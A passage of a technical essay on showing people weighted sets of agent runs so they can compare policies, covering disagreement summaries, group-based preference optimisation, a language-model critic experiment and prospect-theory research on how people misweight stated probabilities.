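| Robot B | 6 | 8 | 6.2 | 8, 8, 8, 8, 8 |

The two summaries look the same, although robot A is worth nearly twice as much. Someone who assumed the clips were typical would underestimate A and overestimate B.

An experiment by Clifford and colleagues shows how much the selection rule can matter. They collected runs from an agent throughout its training on LunarLander, a game about landing a spacecraft, and ranked whole runs by the average importance of their steps. With the formula above, the top five runs earned an average reward of 117 and lasted the full 1,000 steps. When they multiplied importance by a measure of closeness to the goal, the top five earned 207 and lasted 319 steps. Both selections came from the same pool,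 so they can't both match the pool's average. The ranking was meant to find the best runs, and the second rule did this much better, but the experiment didn't include a test with people.

An exact set with an indicator for the level crossing would give runs over the crossing their true weight of 10%. Without the indicator, choosing the exact set with the highest average importance would give those runs the largest weight consistent with the averages.

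### Selecting disagreements between two policies

Showing only where two policies differ seems a natural way to answer a comparison query. Yotam Amitai and Ofra Amir proposed summaries that do this. Their program runs one agent and looks for states in which the other would act differently. It lets both agents continue from each of these states and shows the pairs of clips whose outcomes differ most.

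There is a good mathematical reason to focus on disagreements. For two deterministic policies, the difference in value is

V₂ − V₁ = E[Σ (Q₁(sₜ, π₂(sₜ)) − Q₁(sₜ, π₁(sₜ)))],

where the average is over runs of the second policy, the sum is over its steps, and Q₁ counts the rewards from the remaining steps if the first policy takes over after the chosen action. Every term is zero where the policies choose the same action. The disagreements therefore account for the whole difference, provided that each one counts in proportion to how often the second policy reaches it. A ranking by consequences loses those proportions.

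Suppose two robots act differently at only two junctions. The second robot reaches the first junction in 40% of its runs and gains 1 point by its choice there. It reaches the other junction in 2% of its runs and loses 10 points by its choice there. On average, the second robot is better by 0.4 × 1 − 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 points per run. A summary that puts the largest consequence first would show the 10-point loss, and a viewer would probably choose the first robot.

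Disagreement summaries also leave out faults that the policies share. If both robots scrape the same kerb in every run, the scraping does not affect which is better, but a customer would want to know about it before buying either.

### Preferences that exist only for groups

Some qualities belong to a set as a whole rather than to any single member. *Preference Optimization with Multi-Sample Comparisons* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of asking an image generator for a picture of a software engineer. There is no reason to prefer a picture of a woman to one of a man, or the reverse, but there is reason to prefer ten pictures that show both to ten that show only men. Questions about single pictures would not reveal this preference, however many were asked.

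Their method extends *direct preference optimisation*, or DPO, which trains a model on choices between two single outputs. Each output y has a score

r(y) = β log(π(y) / π₀(y)),

where π₀ is the model before this training, π is the model being trained, and β is a constant. The score rises as training makes the output more probable. DPO minimises

−log σ(r(preferred) − r(rejected)), with σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

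Wang and colleagues replace the two scores with averages over two groups of outputs.

In one experiment, the researchers trained Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, to draw people in various occupations. Each preferred group had six images, one for every combination of two genders and three races, and each rejected group came from the original model. They then tested the trained models on occupations not in the training data. They measured variety with the Simpson index, the chance that two images picked at random, with replacement, differ in gender or race.

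| Model | Gender index | Equivalent gender split | Race index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.110 | 94:6 | 0.124 |
| Ordinary training on the balanced images | 0.318 | 80:20 | 0.454 |
| DPO with single images | 0.283 | 83:17 | 0.447 |
| DPO with groups of six | 0.353 | 77:23 | 0.516 |

Group comparisons gave the best result, but most of the improvement also appeared with ordinary training on the balanced images. In another experiment, a language model had to pick random integers from a range. Training on groups made its choices more even than DPO with single numbers did for 80% of the test prompts, and for a related training method the figure was 95%. The researchers built the preferred groups themselves, so these experiments show what a model can learn from group preferences but don't test people.

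A group's score is the average of its members' scores, so a balanced group can never score higher than both an all-male group and an all-female one. Training still moved the generator towards balance because the rejected groups were mostly skewed towards the same gender. The linear model of Shao and colleagues has the same limit. If the share of women were one of the objectives, an exact weighted set would correctly show it at 50%, but no preference vector could rank 50% above both 0% and 100%. The algorithm would therefore learn the wrong preference from a person who saw the balance and preferred it.

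Groups of runs also give a more accurate estimate of a policy's average worth than single runs do. Suppose that one policy is worth 19 to someone on average and another 18, and that the worth of single runs is normally distributed around these averages with a standard deviation of 4. Comparing one run from each policy gives the right order 57% of the time. Comparing the averages of five runs from each gives it 65% of the time, and 25 runs from each raise this to 81%. An exact set has none of this sampling error.

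Wang and colleagues found a similar effect with answers from a larger and a smaller language model. In one test, they labelled every answer from the larger model as better, which is true on average but often wrong for a particular pair. With these labels, training on groups worked better than training on single pairs. When another model, GPT-4o, judged each comparison instead, groups had no clear advantage.

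Not all later work aims for balance. *Multi-Preference Optimization* (Gupta, Madhavan and colleagues, 2024) splits the answers to each prompt into those that score above average and the rest, and trains the model to favour the first set. A variant gives more weight to answers whose scores are far from the average. The paper models the probability of preferring one set to another as the sum of eʳ over the answers in that set, divided by the sum of eʳ over all the answers, where r is again an answer's score.

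The formula of Gupta and colleagues favours sets with one outstanding member. If one set has scores of 5, 0, 0, 0 and 0 and another has five scores of 3, the formula gives the first set a 60% chance of being preferred, although its average score is 1 and the other's is 3. Wang and colleagues use averages instead, which gives the first set a 12% chance. Both formulas are tools for training models, and neither is based on measurements of how people judge sets. Anyone designing a program to learn from people's answers about weighted sets would need to know which kind of rule people follow.

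### What a language-model critic does with 20 runs

An experiment from 2026 compared several ways of summarising the same runs, but the judge was a language model, so its results are evidence about models and not about people. Abu Hara, Murarri and Zito (2026), in *Reflective Prompted Policy Optimization*, had one call to a language model propose the numbers that define a simple policy. After 20 runs of that policy, a second call, the critic, saw a summary of the runs and revised the numbers. The researchers tried three summaries:

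- one run whose return was close to the average;
- the best, the worst and the median run;
- the median run with statistics on all 20 runs, such as the average, the extremes and the failure rate.

The table gives the results for 1,000 revisions per summary in each of two games, CartPole and Pong. In CartPole, the policy balances a pole on a moving cart for up to 500 points.

| Summary | CartPole: average change | CartPole: revisions that hurt | Pong: average change | Pong: revisions that hurt |
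|---|---|---|---|---|
| One run near the average | +16.0 | 29.3% | +0.64 | 28.8% |
| Best, worst and median | +5.6 | 30.4% | +0.16 | 32.3% |
| Median and statistics | +45.3 | 13.7% | +0.87 | 12.4% |

Showing the critic three runs led to smaller improvements than showing it one. Abu Hara and colleagues attribute this to *salience bias*, a tendency to treat the worst run as representative. In CartPole, 304 revisions made after the critic saw three runs lowered the score. In 233 of them, the critic had mentioned the worst run in its reasoning, and that run was worse than the median. This count alone does not prove that the worst run caused the errors, because the critic may have mentioned it just as often before successful revisions.

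In one example from Pong, the three runs the critic saw scored 2, 3 and 3, and the average of all 20 was 2.95. Since 3 is the maximum, the other 19 runs must all have scored 3. The critic based its revision on the one weaker run and changed six numbers, and the average fell to 0.15. That run was a third of the critic's sample but only 5% of all the runs. A weight of 5% shown next to it would have conveyed this, if the critic had taken the weight into account.

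The third summary came with an extra instruction to change a policy little or not at all if it was already doing well. That instruction probably explains part of the summary's advantage, since needless changes to good policies were a common cause of losses. The best-worst-median summary did slightly better than the third summary on two of the ten tasks, both games with discrete moves and an element of chance.

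### Shortening long runs

With the 11 traffic measures from Amsterdam, someone using the search by Shao and colleagues could see 3,600 runs, which would take 30 hours to watch at 30 seconds each. Two-second clips, as long as the longest that Christiano and colleagues used, would reduce this to two hours.

With clips, however, the set is no longer guaranteed to match the policy's average, because the exact value property applies only to the returns of complete runs. If the clips show the most dramatic moment of each run, their weighted average can be far from V even when the set is exact. The person may also judge a clip by what they expect to happen next, as with any fragment. Printing each run's totals next to its clip would supply the missing information about the listed objectives, but the person would then be comparing numbers more than behaviour.

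Boggess and colleagues reduce each run to the order in which the robots completed its tasks. The program goes through every robot's list of completed tasks and draws a node for each task, labeled with the robots that took part. It adds an arrow to each task from each participating robot's previous task, then removes any arrow that a chain of other arrows implies. If one robot does task A and then C, and another does B and then C, arrows lead from A and B to C. No arrow joins A and B, because the robots share no clock and the program cannot determine which task came first.

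These *Hasse diagrams* are compact. In a warehouse with four robots and 19 tasks, a diagram has 20 nodes, compared with 1,274 for the flowcharts, although each diagram covers one run and the flowcharts cover 100. The diagrams preserve the order of each robot's tasks but leave out time, routes and collisions. The delivery robot's two market runs, one through a clear square and one through a crowd, would have the same diagram because both go from the depot through the market to the customer, even though their returns are (8, 6) and (4, 2). An exact set would show that diagram twice, with weights of 75% and 25%, and readers could not tell what the weights referred to.

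Another approach groups similar states and shows only the main transitions between groups. In a pilot study for *Abstracted Trajectory Visualization for Explainability in Reinforcement Learning* (2024), participants answered questions about an agent's policy from runs shortened this way and from complete runs. Comparing their answers shows how much accuracy people lose when they see only the shortened runs.

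Shortening the runs in a weighted set matters mainly because it can make people misjudge what each run is worth. If it makes a person misjudge every run by at most e points, their value for the set is off by at most e, however many runs it has, and the difference between two sets is off by at most 2e. To measure e, researchers need to know what each run is worth to the participant. One way is to give participants a fixed scoring rule, as *Assessing Policy Updates* (2025) did when they reviewed policies for an agent that collects coloured balls: 4 points for a blue ball, 2 for a green one, −2 for a red one, −3 for lava and −0.1 for each step. Researchers could then check people's judgements of shortened runs, complete runs and whole weighted sets against the correct values.

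## How people read the weights

A person who judges every run in a set correctly still has to combine the runs. In the model of Shao and colleagues, a run with a weight of 10% counts for exactly 10% of the total. Psychologists have studied whether people treat stated probabilities this way, mostly by asking them to choose between gambles for money. A weighted set has the same form as a gamble, so their findings probably apply to sets too, but only by analogy.

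### Probability weighting

Tversky and Kahneman (1992), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*, describe such choices with two functions. A value function says how good or bad each outcome is. A *weighting function* w turns the outcome's probability p into a *decision weight*, which is how much the outcome counts in the choice:

w(p) = p^γ / (p^γ + (1 − p)^γ)^(1/γ)

If γ is 1, the decision weight equals the probability. Below 1, the formula exaggerates small probabilities and shrinks large ones. The median estimates of γ were 0.61 for gains and 0.69 for losses, which give these decision weights:

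| Stated probability | Gains | Losses |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 13% | 11% |
| 10% | 19% | 17% |
| 50% | 42% | 45% |
| 90% | 71% | 77% |

The data came from 25 graduate students, who each attended three one-hour sessions. A computer showed a gamble and its average, and the students said whether they preferred it to each of seven certain amounts. A second, finer series of amounts then narrowed down where they switched. The median student treated a 10% chance of losing $50 as equivalent to losing $8 for certain, although the screen showed the average loss as $5. Printing a policy's average next to its weighted set may therefore not be enough to make people choose by it.

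For the trip to the airport, the formula gives the three-hour drive a decision weight of 17% instead of 10%. If every minute counts as an equal loss, driving then seems to take 0.17 × 180 + 0.83 × 40 ≈ 64 minutes on average instead of 54, so the person takes the 60-minute subway. With Tversky and Kahneman's value function, in which the badness of a loss grows as its size to the power 0.88, driving seems as bad as a trip that always takes 62 minutes, so the person still takes the subway.

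With more than two runs, their ranking matters as well. The theory applies w to cumulative probabilities. For gains, the best run has a decision weight of w(p₁), the best two together have w(p₁ + p₂), and so on down the list. Two exact sets for the same policy can then look very different. In the earlier example with four possible deliveries, a person with preference vector (2, 1) should value the policy at 17. With γ = 0.61 and a linear value function, the results are:

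| What the person sees | Weighted average | Apparent worth |
|---|---|---|
| Exact set with the failed delivery at 40% | 17 | 13.7 |
| Exact set without the failed delivery | 17 | 16.6 |
| All four deliveries with their true probabilities | 17 | 14.0 |

The search for ratios between policies is affected too. Suppose every run of the benchmark is worth the same, doing nothing is worth zero, and the other policy always produces the same run. If that policy is worth half as much as the benchmark, the person should be indifferent when the benchmark's weight in the mixture is 50%. With γ = 0.61, they are indifferent at about 65%, where w reaches one half. A true ratio of 0.8 is measured as 0.95, and one of 0.1 as 0.03. A ratio of one third, as in the earlier example with two specialists, is measured almost correctly because the curve crosses the diagonal near there.

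### How much people differ

One correction would not work for everybody. In Tversky and Kahneman's study, 22 of the 25 students mostly avoided gambles with a small chance of a loss, but the other three mostly accepted them. Such differences can change the airport choice. The drive seems slower than the subway when the three-hour journey counts for more than 14.3%, which happens when γ is below about 0.80. Individual answers were also noisy. When the students valued the same gambles again in a later session, the correlation between the two sets of values averaged only 0.55.

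Later estimates vary widely, partly because researchers have fitted different formulas. Prelec, in *The Probability Weighting Function*, plotted the 1992 curves beside others from 1994 and 1996. Wulff, Mergenthaler-Canseco and Hertwig, in *A Meta-Analytic Review of Two Modes of Learning and the Description-Experience Gap*, list estimates from studies published between 2011 and 2016, in which the parameter corresponding to γ ranges from 0.20 to 0.96 for stated probabilities. They also quote van de Kuilen and Wakker, who wrote in 2011 that the usual pattern prevails but is "certainly not universal".

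Lejarraga and colleagues (2016) estimated the lowest of these figures, 0.20, for choices about medical outcomes, compared with 0.89 for choices about money. People's medical choices depended much less on the stated probabilities. A filmed crash may have a similar effect. If viewers respond to the crash and hardly to its weight, a set that shows a crash at 1% will look almost as bad to them as one that shows it at 5%. This is a guess, because the study concerned a different kind of outcome and did not compare vivid with plain descriptions.

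### Stated weights and sampled outcomes

People can also learn probabilities by watching outcomes occur. In the *sampling paradigm*, participants see two boxes on a screen and click on either to draw an outcome from it, as often as they like. They then choose one box for a final draw that counts. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004) compared such choices with choices between the same gambles described in words and numbers. Wulff and colleagues report the share of participants who took the gamble:

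| Gamble and certain alternative | Probabilities stated | Outcomes sampled |
|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of winning 32, or 3 for certain | 48% | 20% |
| 10% chance of losing 32, or losing 3 for certain | 36% | 72% |
| 80% chance of winning 4, or 3 for certain | 36% | 88% |
| 80% chance of losing 4, or losing 3 for certain | 72% | 44% |

The second row resembles the choice between the drive and the subway. Most people who read the probabilities avoided the risk of a rare large loss, while most of those who sampled accepted it. People generally choose as if they give rare events too much weight when told the probabilities and too little when they learn about the events by sampling.

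The meta-analysis by Wulff and colleagues covers more than 70,000 choices by more than 6,000 people. The average gap between the two conditions was 9.7 or 13.4 percentage points, depending on the measure. The gap was about 20 points when one option was certain and about 7.5 when both were risky. Most comparisons of weighted sets involve two risky options, so 7.5 points is the better guide.

Small samples explain much of the gap. In choices with one certain option, people typically drew only 14 outcomes from the two boxes together. Someone who took seven of those draws from the airport drive would have a 48% chance of never seeing the three-hour journey. Across all the studies in which participants decided when to stop drawing, they missed at least one possible outcome in 36% of trials.

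Sampling error explains only part of the gap. When Wulff and colleagues looked only at trials in which the sampled frequencies were close to the true probabilities, a gap remained in five of the six problems with enough data. It is less clear how people weigh the frequencies they have seen. Of 32 published analyses, 12 found that people gave rare events too little weight, 14 found too much weight, and three found too much weight but less than when probabilities were stated. One found almost no distortion, and two were inconclusive.

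### Watching a run that carries a printed weight

A weighted set of filmed runs combines both ways of learning, but these experiments mostly studied them separately. *Is There a Description-Experience Gap in Choices* mixed them, but by describing one option and letting people sample the other. In a study by Abdellaoui and colleagues (2011), which Wulff and colleagues include in their review, participants sampled and then saw a full list of the possible outcomes. They still gave rare events too much weight, though less than when the researchers stated the probabilities. The claims below about weighted sets are therefore inferences.

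In sampling studies, people neglect rare events mainly because they never see them. Viewers of a weighted set watch every run in it, whatever its weight, so they are more likely to overweight a rare run than to neglect it. Someone who watches one 40-minute drive and one three-hour drive may lean towards treating them as equally common, even though the labels give 90% and 10%. If the viewer's judgement gives 89% weight to the printed labels and 11% to an even split, the three-hour drive counts for 0.89 × 10% + 0.11 × 50% = 14.4%, enough to make the subway seem faster. Probability weighting would also make the three-hour drive count for more than 10%.

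A program could instead play the runs in proportion to their weights, so that the viewer sees nine short drives and one long one in random order. Wulff and colleagues found that the latest outcomes had extra influence when participants chose when to stop sampling, but not in studies where the experimenter fixed the number of draws. This is a reason to play a fixed list. The drawback is that playing ten 30-second clips for each of two policies takes ten minutes per question.

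### Animations and dot displays

Hullman, Resnick and Adar (2015), in *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Outperform Error Bars and Violin Plots*, tested animation as a way to show probabilities in charts. They recruited 288 people online and gave each of them one of three displays of measurements from vials of seawater. Error bars marked the average and the range that held 95% of the measurements. Violin plots used the width of a shape to show how common each value was. The animated display showed the measurement from one vial at a time, for 0.4 seconds each.

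| Question | Average error, animation | Average error, violin plots | Average error, error bars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of one quantity, little variation | 3.7 | 3.8 | 7.8 |
| Average of one quantity, much variation | 9.6 | 4.2 | 2.1 |
| How often B is larger than A (four tasks) | 9–13 points | 35–63 points | 38–60 points |
| How often B is the largest of three | 14 points | 37 points | 36 points |

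The errors in the first two rows are in parts per million. With animation, people were far better at judging how often one quantity exceeded another, but worse at estimating the average of a quantity that varied a lot. Most of the error in those estimates probably came from averaging by eye. Seeing too few frames can't explain most of it, because the median viewer saw 89 frames per screen, and with a standard deviation of 17, the average of 89 frames is typically within about 1.8 of the true average.

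For weighted sets this is a serious drawback, because the linear model depends on the average. An animation of the airport example would show the drive beating the subway in nine frames out of ten, whether the tenth drive took three hours or ten. This would encourage people to count wins, and the policy with more wins can be the worse one. *Hypothetical Outcome Plots Help Untrained Observers Judge Trends in Ambiguous Data* (Kale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2019) reports two more experiments that favour animation, but participants again had to recognise a pattern rather than estimate an average.

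Marking the average on the chart is an obvious remedy, but it can slightly bias people's estimates and decisions. Kale, Kay and Hullman (2020) found this when they tested four types of chart, each with and without the average marked. The bias suggests that people gave less attention to the variation, which a traveller with a flight to catch needs to notice.

Another approach is to show probabilities as counts. Hullman and colleagues cite earlier research showing that people reason better about frequencies, such as "10 times out of 100", than about probabilities, and they asked for answers as frequencies. A *quantile dotplot* shows a distribution as a fixed number of dots, each standing for an equal share of the probability. With 20 dots, the airport drive has 18 at 40 minutes and two at three hours.

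Fernandes, Walls and colleagues (2018), in *Uncertainty Displays Using Quantile Dotplots or CDFs Improve Transit Decision-Making*, tested whether such displays improve decisions as well as estimates. Participants decided when to catch a bus, with payments that rewarded good choices. Dotplots made their decisions more consistent, with a standard deviation within one person of 3 percentage points, 4 points less than in the control condition. Cumulative probability curves did nearly as well. Both were better than text, whose effect depended on which probability interval it mentioned. However, these displays showed only one quantity, the bus's arrival time. Separate dotplots for speed and safety would not show which fast runs were also unsafe.

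### Three copies in ten

One way to show the weights is to repeat whole runs, which keeps each run's scores together. A run with weight 0.3 appears three times in a list of ten, so the reader can give every picture equal importance. Barman's approximate lists already have this form, but the weights of an exact set usually need rounding.

The market route has a clear run weighted 75% and a crowded run weighted 25%. Four copies, three clear and one crowded, show these weights exactly. With ten copies, the nearest choices are eight clear and two crowded, or seven and three. For the person with preference vector (2, 1), the market route is worth 19 and the ring road 18, but the ten-copy displays make the market route worth 19.6 or 18.4. If this person can detect only differences of more than one point, they should find the two routes indistinguishable. The display with eight clear runs widens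 the difference to 1.6 points, so they would choose the market route. Because adding copies can increase the error, a program should try several numbers of copies and keep the one with the smallest error.

To limit this error, a program can round every weight down to a whole number of copies, then give the remaining copies to the runs that lost the most weight in rounding. With m runs and N total copies, this misplaces at most m/(4N) of the total weight. The value a person gives the policy therefore changes by at most that fraction of the difference in value between the runs they rate best and worst.

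| Runs in the set | 10 copies | 20 copies | 100 copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5% | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| 4 | 10% | 5% | 1% |
| 12 | 30% | 15% | 3% |

Rare events again cause the most trouble. To show a crash with a weight of 0.1%, the display needs 1,000 copies, only one of them the crash, or a separate line labeled "one run in 1,000".

### Many runs and small differences

The number of runs also strains the reader. Psychologists' estimates of how many items people can hold in mind at once range from about four to about seven. With two objectives, one question can show six runs, each with a weight and two scores, for 18 numbers in all. With the 11 traffic measures from Amsterdam, it can show 24 runs and 288 numbers. Memory limits readers less with a printed list than with clips watched one after another, because they can look back at the list. But they still have to average the scores, and many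 would probably take a shortcut such as comparing the worst runs.

The last questions of the binary search also require people to notice very small changes. In the earlier example, the speed specialist is worth 24 to the person, so one percentage point of its weight is worth 0.24. To detect a difference of 0.1, the person must notice a change of about 0.4 percentage points. A display with 100 copies cannot show this change, because the weights in two of the last three questions, 34.4% and 33.6%, both round to 34 copies.

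Tversky and Kahneman conclude that people are relatively insensitive to differences between middling probabilities. With γ = 0.61, raising a weight from 30% to 35% raises the decision weight by only 2.6 points, so the change feels about half as large as it is. If someone cannot notice changes of less than five points, their threshold ε in this example is about 1.2, no matter how well they can tell the runs apart. The search should stop there, since further answers would mostly be guesses.

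### Telling misread weights from a dislike of risk

A traveller who takes the subway may be exaggerating the 10%, or may have a flight to catch and good reason to avoid the long drive. One choice cannot tell these apart, but a second question can help. It adds a 50% chance that a blockage makes the journey take three hours, whichever way the traveller goes:

| | Drive | Subway |
|---|---|---|
| First question | 40 minutes (90%), three hours (10%) | 60 minutes (100%) |
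| Second question | 40 minutes (45%), three hours (55%) | 60 minutes (50%), three hours (50%) |

If someone gives each journey a fixed value, however extreme, and weights it by its true probability, their answer must stay the same, because the blockage adds the same amount to both options and halves the difference between them. Someone with γ = 0.69 for losses and a linear value for time switches from the subway to driving. To them, the drive seems to take 64 minutes and the subway 60 in the first question, but 108 and 114 in the second. The display should give only the combined weights, because a reader who sees the blockage listed separately may ignore it. Asking each question twice would show how many switches are accidental.

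Tversky and Kahneman used a test of this type on 156 money managers. In the first problem, 68% chose a guaranteed $25,000 over a gamble on the stock market that could pay $75,000, $25,000 or nothing. The second problem removed a $25,000 payment that both options shared, and 77% chose the option that could pay $75,000. In all, 53% of the managers made both of these choices, which no fixed set of values for the payments can explain.

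The test does not show whether people misread a weight or read it correctly and still let it count too much. To find out, researchers could vary the weight on the three-hour drive and pay a fixed bonus for naming the option with the shorter average time, so that attitudes to risk do not matter. The correct answer changes from the drive to the subway when that weight reaches 14.3%, but someone who applied the weighting function with γ = 0.69 would change at about 7.5%. People who answer these questions correctly but still switch options between the two travel questions have understood the display, so a clearer one is unlikely to change their choices.
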